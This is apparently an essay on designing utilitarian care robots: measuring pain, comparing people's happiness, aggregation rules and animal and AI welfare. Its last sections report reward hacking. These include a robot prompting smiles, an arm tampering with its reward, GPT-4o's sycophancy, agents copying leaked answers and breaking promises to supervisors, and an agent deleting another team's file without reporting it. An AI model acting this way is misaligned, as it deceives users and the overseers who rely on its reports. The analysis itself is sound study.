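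Redelmeier and Kahneman found something similar in hospital patients in 1996. During colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, 154 patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and afterwards they judged how bad the whole procedure had been. These judgements correlated well with the average of the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes (0.67), but hardly at all with the length of the procedure (0.03).

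Two invented procedures show how far apart the measures can get.

| Pain in each minute | Total pain | Average of worst and last minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4, 2 | 21 | 5 |

The second procedure contains more pain, but patients who afterwards judge a procedure by its worst moment and its ending will say it was better. The totals are valid only if the pain ratings are cardinal, so that a minute at 8 is as bad as four minutes at 2. The second procedure contains more pain even without this assumption, because it adds two painful minutes to the first.

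*Memories of Colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial of a gentler ending with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the final moments as less painful (1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 for the others) and the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the following years. The odds ratio was 1.41, a difference of roughly eight percentage points given that about 43% of all the patients returned.

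### Which should the robot serve?

Suppose a robot is helping with Anna's colonoscopy and can suggest when to withdraw the instrument. It should suggest withdrawing straight away if its goal is to minimise her pain as she feels it, but waiting three minutes if its goal is for her to rate the procedure well tomorrow.

A hedonist should start with the pain as Anna feels it. A memory is neither pleasant nor painful when nobody is recalling it, so a bad memory counts only through what it causes, such as dread before the next appointment or a decision not to go. These effects can be large. If the wait makes Anna more likely to have her next examination, and that examination finds a cancer early, the benefit far outweighs three minutes of mild discomfort.

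Ben, by contrast, will have forgotten the procedure by the next day, so a gentler ending would give him three more minutes of discomfort and very little benefit. The robot should suggest finishing as soon as possible. A robot that relied on ratings collected afterwards would have no reason to suggest this, and if Ben could not remember enough to give a rating, it would have no record of his pain.

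Midazolam, a common sedative for colonoscopies, can leave patients awake enough to respond but with little memory of the procedure afterwards. If only remembered pain mattered, a drug that erased the memory would be as good as one that stopped the pain. That is hard to believe when the patient is groaning on the table. The robot would therefore need to watch for signs of pain and ask Anna about it during the procedure, even if she might say the next day that it was fine.

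On a preference theory, the robot should do what Anna wants, but the cold-water experiment shows how much her answer could depend on when she is asked. Most of the students wanted to repeat the longer trial after experiencing both. If the experimenters had instead offered them a minute of cold water with or without another half-minute of slightly less cold water, probably few would have chosen the extra half-minute. The robot could tell Anna beforehand what the extra three minutes are for and let her decide. Often she won't need to choose, because more pain relief at the worst moment would improve both the procedure and her memory of it.

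## Comparing and adding the happiness of different people

Even if ratings, response times and pain scores gave the robot an accurate cardinal scale of happiness for Anna and another for Ben, it still could not add the two together. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer can both be accurate, but a five-degree rise on one does not cancel a five-degree fall on the other. We can learn how their units compare by putting both thermometers in the same water, but nobody has found an equivalent test for two people's happiness.

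### If Ben feels things more strongly

When a staff member scored the afternoon with JEREMY, music came to 1.1 and quiet to 0.3. Adding the scores this way treats "somewhat displeasurable" as the same amount of displeasure for both residents. Suppose instead that Ben's feelings are three times as strong as his scores indicate.

$$\text{Music: } 1.6 + 3 \times (-0.5) = 0.1$$

$$\text{Quiet: } -0.5 + 3 \times 0.8 = 1.9$$

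The robot should now leave the room quiet. A much smaller correction would also reverse the choice. If we multiply Ben's scores by $k$, the totals are equal when $1.6 - 0.5k = -0.5 + 0.8k$, which gives $k \approx 1.6$.

Ben's choices may reveal nothing about $k$. Whether $k$ is 1 or 3, he prefers quiet to music and would probably pick the same entries from JEREMY's menu, because he can compare his feelings only with other feelings of his own.

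The robot does not need to know which of the two is happier overall. The economist John Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that a sum requires us to compare differences in people's utility but not their levels. If Ben is just more cheerful and we add ten points to all his scores, both totals rise by ten and music still has the higher total.

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper for control engineers, explains why the robot cannot use only each resident's ranking of the options and ignore strength of feeling. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions at once: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher; the group's ranking of two options must not depend on what people think of a third; and no single person's ranking may always decide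 the result. Arrow's theorem assumes that we cannot compare one person's welfare with another's, and Amartya Sen later showed that allowing some comparisons eases the problem.

### Robbins's doubt

In the 1930s, many English economists accepted an argument for redistributing income. The more money people have, the less they value an extra pound, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one increases total satisfaction. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that this argument compares satisfactions in two different minds. We can find out how a man ranks bread against other things he could buy and compare his ranking with the baker's. But the claim that one of them gets more satisfaction than the other "can never be verified by observation or introspection".

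Robbins was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, but he wanted economists to admit that this was an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding. His position was milder than the one people often cite him for, that comparing different people's happiness is meaningless. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 comment in which he called his politics "provisional utilitarianism" and said he found most political calculations that did not treat people as equal "morally revolting".

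A robot built on Robbins's terms would need no information about how strongly Ben feels compared with Anna. Its designers would set $k$ to 1 and say so in the manual. JEREMY also uses $k = 1$. Setting $k$ to 1 is probably the most honest option, but it gives the wrong answer if Ben suffers three times as much as Anna, and the robot could not detect the mistake.

### Harsanyi's appeal to a shared psychology

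Harsanyi thought that economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's happiness. If he had a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, he would give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, and he would usually have some idea who that was. People make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes.

He turned this into a formula. Let $A_i$ be person *i*'s circumstances, and let $R_i$ list the personal characteristics that affect how *i* responds to them, which come from genes, education and experience. Then

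$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)$$

The function $V$ stands for the psychological laws that produce feelings, so it is the same for everybody. Anna and Ben react differently to the dance record because they have different values of $R$. Perhaps Ben's hearing aid makes brass instruments painfully harsh. If Anna would suffer just as much with his ears and his history, we have a reason to think $k$ is above 1.

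Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about $V$ and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but said that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He thought some cases might be hopeless, such as deciding how much pleasure the admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really get from it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that comparing feelings makes no sense at all. It is less useful to a robot, which would need to know each resident's circumstances and characteristics as well as $V$. A nurse can start from how she would feel herself, but a robot would have to learn $V$ from data. If the data were people's own ratings, their units would be unknown, as Ben's are. The robot could learn instead from nurses' judgements about which resident minds more, but it would then learn the nurses' errors too.

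The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparing people's happiness. His unit, taken from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If Ben can distinguish 30 such steps between the music and the quiet, and Anna only 20, the robot should choose quiet. To count the steps, the robot would have to ask each resident repeatedly whether one moment felt any better than another. We would also have to accept that a barely noticeable improvement is worth the same to everyone, which favours people who notice smaller differences.

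### Giving everyone the same range

Another answer, which economists call relative utilitarianism, avoids estimating $k$. We give each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1, place the others in between, and add up the scores for each option. Earlier, the robot had three options, which scored +6, −1 and +1 for Anna and −2, +3 and +1 for Ben. After rescaling, the scores are:

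| Option | Anna | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft music | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.89 |

Before rescaling, music had the highest total, at 4 against 2 for each of the others, but now it ties with quiet. With only two people and two options, rescaling amounts to a vote, because each person has one option at 1 and the other at 0. The totals therefore always tie if the two people disagree.

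The results can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the robot could also play a recording of bagpipes, which would score 0 for Anna and −7 for Ben on the original scales. Ben's range now runs from −7 to +3, so music rises to 0.5 for him and soft music to 0.8. The totals become 1.5 for music, 1 for quiet and 1.09 for soft music. The robot therefore plays music, and Ben gets a worse afternoon because it has an extra option that he would hate even more. This breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third.

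The designers can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, perhaps at the worst and best afternoons each resident could possibly have. The robot then needs information about what those afternoons would be like. It also has to treat the distance between them as equal for everyone, which removes any real difference in strength of feeling from the comparison. A hedonist would consider that an error, but someone who agrees with Robbins would see it as a fair way to give each resident an equal say.

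*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) already uses a version of this method. It represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights, scales each list to a standard length, and then averages the lists. The paper notes that the method requires a common normalization and that other normalizations are possible. The choice affects how much each criterion counts. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about urgency, and another cares equally about urgency and expected survival. If we scale each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, survival gets about 41% as much weight as urgency in the average. If we make the weights themselves add up to 1, survival gets about 33% as much.

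Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, offer a more general account of such choices. They count people's utilities as comparable if we can measure them in the same unit, such as a quantity of some good that each person values at a steady rate. Suppose Anna would give up 20 minutes of telephone calls to have music instead of quiet, and Ben would give up 30 to have quiet instead of music. By this measure, quiet is better by 10 minutes. The result can depend on the unit, though. If Anna would give up ten chocolates for music and Ben would give up only five for quiet, music is better when we measure in chocolates.

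Caradonna and Raines prove that, when preferences are sufficiently varied and follow expected utility, practically every method of this kind is one of three or a mixture of them: adding utilities derived from people's choices between gambles, rescaling, and a rule named after John Nash that multiplies people's gains. These methods differ only in the unit they use. A robot could learn the necessary trade-offs by watching what people give up, which is far easier than measuring what they feel. But Caradonna and Raines don't claim that the units match people's feelings, and someone still has to choose a unit, such as telephone calls or chocolates. Money would be an especially poor choice if Ben were much richer than Anna, because he could offer more for his quiet without wanting it more.

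### Harsanyi's theorem

So far, the argument has been about how to add. Utilitarians also need a reason to add at all. Bentham told his readers to sum the pleasures and pains, but never said why the sum was the right thing to calculate. Harsanyi supplied an argument in a 1955 article, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present, its premises are:

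1. What is better or worse for each person, including under uncertainty, follows the rules of expected utility.
2. What is morally better or worse follows those rules too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

None of these premises involves adding people's happiness. To see where the adding comes from, suppose that Anna would love a trip to a concert and Ben a trip to the sea, and that neither cares about the other's trip. The robot can toss a coin to decide who goes, using one of two rules. Under the first, both go on their trips if it lands heads and both stay at home if it lands tails. Under the second, only Anna goes if it lands heads and only Ben goes if it lands tails.

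Anna has a 50% chance of her trip either way, and so does Ben. By the third premise, the two coin tosses are equally good. By the second, the moral value $M$ of each toss is the average of the values of its two results. If we set the value of their both staying at home to 0, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}M(\text{both}) = \tfrac{1}{2}M(\text{Anna only}) + \tfrac{1}{2}M(\text{Ben only})$$

and doubling both sides shows that the value of both trips is the sum of the values of each. The first premise provides a number for everything between staying at home and a perfect trip. If Anna would be equally happy with a rainy trip or a 40% chance of a perfect one, the rainy trip has a utility of 0.4 for her. The general result is

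$$M = w_A u_A + w_B u_B$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities and the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ are positive.

These premises are mild for such a strong conclusion, but people who care about equality have a reason to object to the third. The first coin toss guarantees that Anna and Ben end up in the same position, whereas the second guarantees that one stays at home while the other is out. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first.

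The theorem also does not fix the weights beyond requiring them to be positive. A weight of 3 for Ben fits the premises as well as a weight of 1, so the robot cannot use the theorem to decide whether to play the music. Greaves accepts this criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, even though her article defends Harsanyi. On her account, the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

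### Sen's objection

Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that the result was utilitarianism. He called it a theorem "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). The theorem's utilities come from how people rank gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being.

Utility and pleasure can differ even for one person. Suppose Ben is indifferent between soft music for certain and a coin toss between quiet and loud music. His utility for soft music is then halfway between his utilities for the other two. But when the robot asks him to rate his afternoons as they happen, he gives quiet music 100, soft music 25 and loud music 0. Perhaps he is willing to accept soft music because he hates taking chances. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 would fit his choices, and these are the square roots of his ratings. If everyone were like Ben, applying the theorem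 would mean adding up the square roots of people's pleasure rather than the pleasure itself.

Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while refusing to use the word. Greaves thinks Sen's objection is a dispute about words. In her view, terms such as "well-being" did not refer to any one cardinal scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale that comes from gambles.

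She may be right about the nineteenth century, but a robot that collects ratings has two sets of numbers for the same afternoons, and its designers have to choose between them. To apply Harsanyi's theorem, the robot would need to know how each resident ranks gambles. It could ask about those rankings more easily than it could measure pleasure, but it would still need another source for each person's weight.

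### Who gets what

Even if the designers settle on a common unit, a total ignores how the happiness is distributed. One resident at 36 and another at 0 have the same total as two residents at 18 each. The invented scores below show the results of other rules, where 0 means an afternoon that is neither good nor bad.

| Option | Anna | Ben | Sum | Average | Sum of square roots | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
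| Music | 36 | 0 | **36** | **18** | 6 | 0 |
| Soft music | 25 | 4 | 29 | 14.5 | **7** | 4 |
| Quiet | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 6 | **9** |

The sum and the average always rank the options the same way when the same people count in every option. They can disagree when the number of people counted differs between options, which a careless programmer could allow. If the robot maximises the average happiness of whoever is in the sitting room, it can play the music, wheel Ben into the corridor, and raise the average from 18 to 36. The designers should count Ben wherever he is. The choice between sum and average then matters only for decisions that affect how many people exist, which a care robot will rarely face.

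Adding square roots gives extra weight to people who are worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. Raising Ben from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the total, while raising Anna from 25 to 36 adds only 1, so soft music wins. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it requires more information than any other rule in the table, because the robot would need to know where zero is on each person's scale as well as the size of the unit. If we add 9 points to every score, music beats soft music by 9.71 to 9.44, although nobody's gains or losses have changed.

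The last column follows the maximin principle, which ranks each option by how the worst-off person does. The philosopher John Rawls used it to judge how societies treat their worst-off members. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) proposes it for driverless cars, care machines and other robots. He argues that morality developed to solve the practical problem of how self-interested creatures can cooperate, and that maximin solves it best. He therefore treats ethics as engineering, and thinks robots might eventually do it better than people.

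Maximin requires the robot to compare levels of happiness but not differences. It has to determine that Ben is worse off than Anna with soft music, but not by how much. Rawls later identified the worst-off by their share of "primary goods", such as income and rights, instead of their utility. A robot could probably apply a similar test to something it can count, such as hours of help.

The drawback, as with the earlier scores, is that no gain to Anna can make up for even a small loss to Ben. Leben also says the rule can give a unique decision in the most difficult dilemmas, but two options that leave the worst-off person at 9 will tie, even if they differ greatly for everyone else. The usual way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst-off person in each option.

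### The utility monster

Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets far more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Suppose a third resident, Carl, gains 50 points from every hour the robot spends with him, while Anna and Ben gain 5. A robot that maximises the total would spend the whole day with Carl. It would do so even if Ben missed his lunch and lost 30 points, because that is less than the 50 points Carl gains from an hour.

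One reply is that nobody is like Carl. Pleasures usually wear off, so by the fourth hour he may be gaining less than Anna would. The philosopher Jake Nebel also points out that Harsanyi's premises alone do not imply that utility monsters are possible. That would take a further assumption, such as that utility has no upper limit. But Carl could take most of the robot's day with only finite happiness, as long as he gained more from each of those hours than either of the other two people would.

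Rescaling stops Carl, because his whole range of happiness counts for no more than Anna's. Maximin stops him too, but it can create the same problem with another resident. Suppose Dora is so ill that an hour of the robot's attention raises her from 1 point to only 1.01. She remains the worst-off resident however long the robot stays, so under maximin it must spend every hour of the day with her.

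A more likely problem is a resident who sounds like Carl only because he exaggerates. If he describes every record as ecstasy and every silence as agony, a robot that adds up reports will give him what he wants. Rescaling helps with people who exaggerate everything, but someone can still exaggerate selectively by rating one record 1 and all the others 0.

### Who is in the sum?

Every rule in the table needs a list of people, and JEREMY's users write that list themselves. Suppose a night nurse is asleep in the room next door, and the music is very likely to wake her, which she would find very displeasurable. That adds −1.6 to the original total for music, which falls from 1.1 to −0.5. Quiet stays at 0.3, so it is now the better choice. A robot that counted only the residents would wrongly choose music, even though its arithmetic was correct. A utilitarian robot should count anyone it affects,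 so it has to find out who those people are, including those in other rooms.

A robot that adds up happiness should also count animals that can feel pleasure or pain. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner designed to spare ladybirds and other beneficial insects. When something is in its path, the robot uses a decision tree to determine whether it is an animal and, if so, how large. The suction endangers a ladybird but not a cat, so the robot stops for the ladybird and may alert its owner or try to scare the insect away. To recognise a ladybird, it would combine colour sensors, a check for spots, and image recognition of the whole animal, since a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Bendel planned for students in Switzerland to build a prototype.

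LADYBIRD protects animals without calculating any utilities. Its decision tree sorts them by features such as species and size, but does not count them or estimate what they feel. Bendel favors sparing ladybirds partly because people like them and they eat aphids. He also suggests that buyers who want their spiders vacuumed up could have a different version, because the owner's morality is what counts in the home. A utilitarian would object that a spider's pain, if it feels any, is equally bad whatever the owner's morality.

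To count insects properly, we would need a probability that they feel anything and a weight for their feelings relative to ours. We know neither, and there are so many animals that even a low weight could make their welfare dominate the sum. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* accepts a similar conclusion, that there is a strong case for putting animal welfare ahead of human welfare in the world as it is.

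The robot's own happiness might count too. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured what they call functional wellbeing, or how far an AI system acts as if things can go well or badly for it. The study covered 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers compared several measures, including the models' self-reports and their preferences between experiences, and found that the measures agreed more closely in larger models. They also found a zero point between good and bad experiences. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30, tedious tasks −0.33, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules −1.63. The models tended to end bad conversations when they had a way to do so.

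Ren and colleagues say that today's systems are "not necessarily conscious". The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* calls subjective experience in AI an open question and recommends precaution. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) sets moral status aside, argues that such states, if they exist, matter because they affect what AI systems do, and proposes three tests for attributing them. A classical utilitarian still can't determine from these sources whether to add the robot's −0.33 to Anna's and Ben's scores, because a system may behave as though an experience is bad without feeling any pain.

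Even if the robot did feel something, its happiness score would not be in the same units as Anna's. Harsanyi's method of comparing people's happiness relies on a psychology that people share, and a language model may not share it. Strong preferences are not enough to show how much pleasure a model feels either. In contrived settings, models chose to receive a piece of text optimised to please them over saving a human life. If we took that choice as a measure of pleasure, we would have built a utility monster, a being whose pleasure counts for so much that it outweighs the welfare of others.

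Software also makes it hard to say how many individuals there are. If ten thousand care robots run the same model and each copy feels a little bored, a utilitarian counts ten thousand small pains. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) rejects the equal weights behind that count. It proposes that an agent weight each being's wellbeing by how much of the agent's own identity that being carries, and compares deleting redundant copies to closing browser tabs. A utilitarian could reply that it is still worse for ten thousand copies to be bored than for one.

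### A robot that negotiates with itself

A service robot with two people waiting has a second or two to decide whom to help. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide without comparing the two people's happiness. In the paper's example, a robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy.

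Each user has a profile that ranks, from 1 to 5, how much priority various kinds of people should get.

| Give priority to | Alice's profile | Bob's profile |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The robot takes each side in turn, starting with Bob because he is interrupting. Its first offer on his behalf reveals only that he is elderly. The robot scores this offer using Alice's profile, which gives Bob's age 2 points and Alice's own needs 4 + 3 = 7, so it rejects the offer. It then makes an offer for Alice. If it reveals the child first, Bob's profile gives the child 5 points and his own age 4, so the robot accepts on his behalf and keeps helping Alice. If neither side accepts and there is nothing left to reveal, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served.

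The robot never adds a number from Alice's profile to one from Bob's, so it does not need a common unit. It does add the ranks within each profile, which assumes that the steps from 1 to 5 are equally spaced. Reichert and colleagues describe the method as inspired by utilitarianism, but the ranks express opinions about who should go first, not how much better off Alice or Bob would be. If Bob were in agony and his profile gave little priority to people in pain, the robot would give his agony little weight when it followed his profile.

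The researchers tested the system on a simulated robot with ten fictional users. They paired each user with every other in both roles, which made 90 cases, and worked out the expected results by hand. The program's decisions matched all 90. Each decision took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including roughly a second to load the second user's data. The test shows that the program follows its rules quickly and correctly, but not that real people would consider the results fair.

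The result also did not depend on which user was interrupting, though the rules do not guarantee this. If two users each rank the other's needs above their own, the robot will accept the first offer it makes, and whoever interrupts will go first. The ten fictional users evidently included no such pair.

Reichert and colleagues suggest handling larger groups by negotiating between two users at a time, but leave open how to combine the results. The results could form a cycle in which Alice gives way to Bob, Bob to a third user, and the third user to Alice.

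## What happens when a machine is trained to raise a happiness score

Even if the designers agree on a score for everyone's happiness, they still have to make the robot act on it. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The robot tries an action, a program works out a number called the reward, and training adjusts the robot so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Nobody has to program the movements, because the robot finds them by trial and error. Training normally aims for the largest expected total over time,

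$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

### Does reinforcement learning make a robot a utilitarian?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning brings in "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". She compares a classical utilitarian, who seeks to maximise pleasure over pain, with a reinforcement learner, which is trained to maximise a reward signal. Both judge actions one at a time. Roff concludes that designers who use the method have adopted a moral theory, perhaps without noticing, along with its problems.

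The formula has the same structure as consequentialism, and Roff is right that whoever writes the reward makes an ethical choice. But the formula doesn't specify what is good or whose good counts. One designer can penalise the robot's own lies, as a deontologist might want, and another can give points only for Ben's comfort, ignoring Anna's. Both robots learn by the same method, but neither is a utilitarian.

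Roff expects the objection that "utility" in mathematics is unrelated to utility in ethics. She answers that economists and game theorists took the idea from moral philosophy, starting with Bentham. Even if she is right about the history, a robot's reward still measures whatever its designers chose to measure.

Her comparison also treats the robot's reward, any pleasure the robot might feel, and the happiness of the people around it as the same thing. The reward is a number in a training program, and we have no good reason to think that a robot enjoys a high one. Over a fixed number of steps, a robot that gets 0 for success and −1 for failure should learn the same behaviour as one that gets 1 and 0. If reward were pleasure, the first robot could never feel pleasure and the second could never feel pain, even though they would behave the same way.

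A utilitarian designer wants to increase people's happiness, which is separate from the score the machine is trained to raise. Engineers call it reward hacking when a machine earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Roff compares this to a father who plays push-pin and ignores his children, and compares a machine that tampers with its own reward signal to a person in Nozick's experience machine. Yet a utilitarian would tell the father to stop, because his children's unhappiness counts as much as his fun. A robot that holds a photograph of a smiling face up to its own camera resembles an egoist more than a utilitarian, because it raises its own score without making anyone happier.

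Training favours behaviour that earned reward, but a robot can behave that way without having any notion of reward, so its training alone doesn't show what the finished machine pursues. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models rather than robots in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of an OpenAI model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task.

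With a version of the model from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had gone through safety training. So reinforcement learning can produce a machine that acts for the sake of reward, as Roff describes, but this does not follow from the formula, and researchers have to measure how much a machine acts this way.

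### A robot that collects smiles

Robots that learn from smiles already exist. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, programmed a robot called Reeti to choose among types of jokes, grimaces and sounds. Its reward was the average of two estimated probabilities, that the listener was smiling and that they were laughing, measured from the punchline onwards. In a study with 24 people, the learning robot was significantly better at telling jokes than a version that did not learn. Reeti could get smiles only by being entertaining, but a companion robot with more options could behave much worse with the same kind of reward.

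Suppose a robot earns 1 point whenever its camera detects a smile on Anna's face. It can help with her quilt, tell a joke, or say "Give me a smile, Anna!" Before training, it mostly helps and jokes. The table shows 100 invented attempts and their true effect on Anna's happiness, which the robot cannot detect.

| Action | Attempts | Smiles | Effect when she smiles | Effect when she doesn't | Average effect |
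|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 50 | 30 | +5 | +1 | +3.4 |
| Joking | 40 | 28 | +2 | −1 | +1.1 |
| Prompting | 10 | 9 | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |

In these records, a smile is a good proxy for happiness. Anna gains an average of 2.9 points on the 67 occasions when she smiles and only 0.2 on the other 33. A designer who checked the proxy before training would have good reason to approve it.

But helping earns an average reward of 0.6, joking 0.7 and prompting 0.9, so a robot that learns to collect as many smiles as possible will prompt Anna every time. The share of attempts that produce a smile rises from 67% to 90%, while the average effect on her happiness falls from about +2 to −1.

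The designer read the records correctly. Smiles went with happiness in them because the robot mostly did things Anna liked and rarely asked her to smile. Training changed what the robot did, and after that a smile was mainly evidence that the robot had asked for one. A more accurate camera would not help, because Anna really did smile.

### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found something very similar with a physical robot arm. It studied Robometer, a model that uses camera images to score how well a robot is carrying out an instruction, in this case to open the middle drawer. Given one successful and one failed attempt by the original robot, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But in most of those failures, the robot had made almost no progress. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only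 54% of the time, little better than chance.

The researchers trained the robot's controller in simulation and then ran it on a real arm, with 120 trials for each version.

| Version | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Rewarded by Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Rewarded for actual success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
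| Rewarded by a corrected score | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A designer who looked only at the middle column would think that Robometer had worked. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a robot for moving too far from its original behaviour:

$$p(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0(\tau)$ is how often the robot originally did $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is the reward for it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a kind of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for everything it could replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 and success scored 0.64, while the average for all attempts was 0.32, so both became more common. In Anna's case the overall average is 0.67, so helping, which scores 0.6, becomes rarer as soon as training begins.

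The corrected score removed the problem. After each simulated attempt, the program put every object that the instruction had not mentioned back in its original place and scored the new picture. Opening the wrong drawer then scored very low. The correction has no obvious equivalent for Anna, because no simulator can show what her face would have looked like without the prompting.

A robot may also interfere with its reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that earned reward for reaching a target, but could tamper with its reward by moving into a particular region, as if holding down a button. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this, but a common learning algorithm found it consistently once a target happened to fall inside the region.

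### Flattery and cheating in software

The best-known failure of this kind outside the laboratory involved a chatbot. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

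The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. The company's tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was the wrong call. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up for a single answer is feedback of this kind, much like one of Anna's smiles. OpenAI did not work out how much of the flattery came from the ratings, and it presented its explanation as an early assessment.

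*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training software agents, shows how such behaviour starts. During one early training run, the agents found copies of the correct solutions that the designers had left where the agents could access them. They cheated this way in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, so the cheating would probably have spread if the researchers had not removed the copies.

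In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its tests. One test measures how often software agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

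None of the 20 models in that test was controlling a robot, and the results do not show why some cheated so much more than others. Roff predicts that agents instructed to maximise will hack their rewards, but at least one model cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce such cheating.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to use several measures, since a trick that raises all of them is harder to find. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) proposes a reward for robots that help people with dementia talk about their memories. The reward combines scores for the person's responses, mood and confusion with a bonus of 15 for completing the session and a penalty of 200 for ending it early. Roff objects that there is no principled way to choose such numbers. With a penalty of 200, the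 robot could easily learn to keep a tired person talking. OpenAI was also using several signals, and adding one more seems to have made its model worse.

The designers could instead make the robot uncertain about its goal, so that it treats smiles as evidence of what Anna wants. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a prompted smile being worth +1 or −1. Prompting then has an expected value of 0, so the robot stops doing it or asks Anna whether she minds. It still ranks jokes, at 0.7, above helping, at 0.6, and will never correct this unless its designers included the possibility that help matters more to her than smiles show. Roff adds that learning what people want does not settle what they ought to get, giving the example of a misanthrope who secretly wants to pinch people.

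A robot that learns what Anna wants might also change what she wants, perhaps by making her easier to please. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) defends utilitarian machines and proposes that they judge later outcomes by people's earlier values. The robot then couldn't raise its score by changing what Anna wants, because the score would still depend on her earlier values. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and the robot would have to tell the difference.

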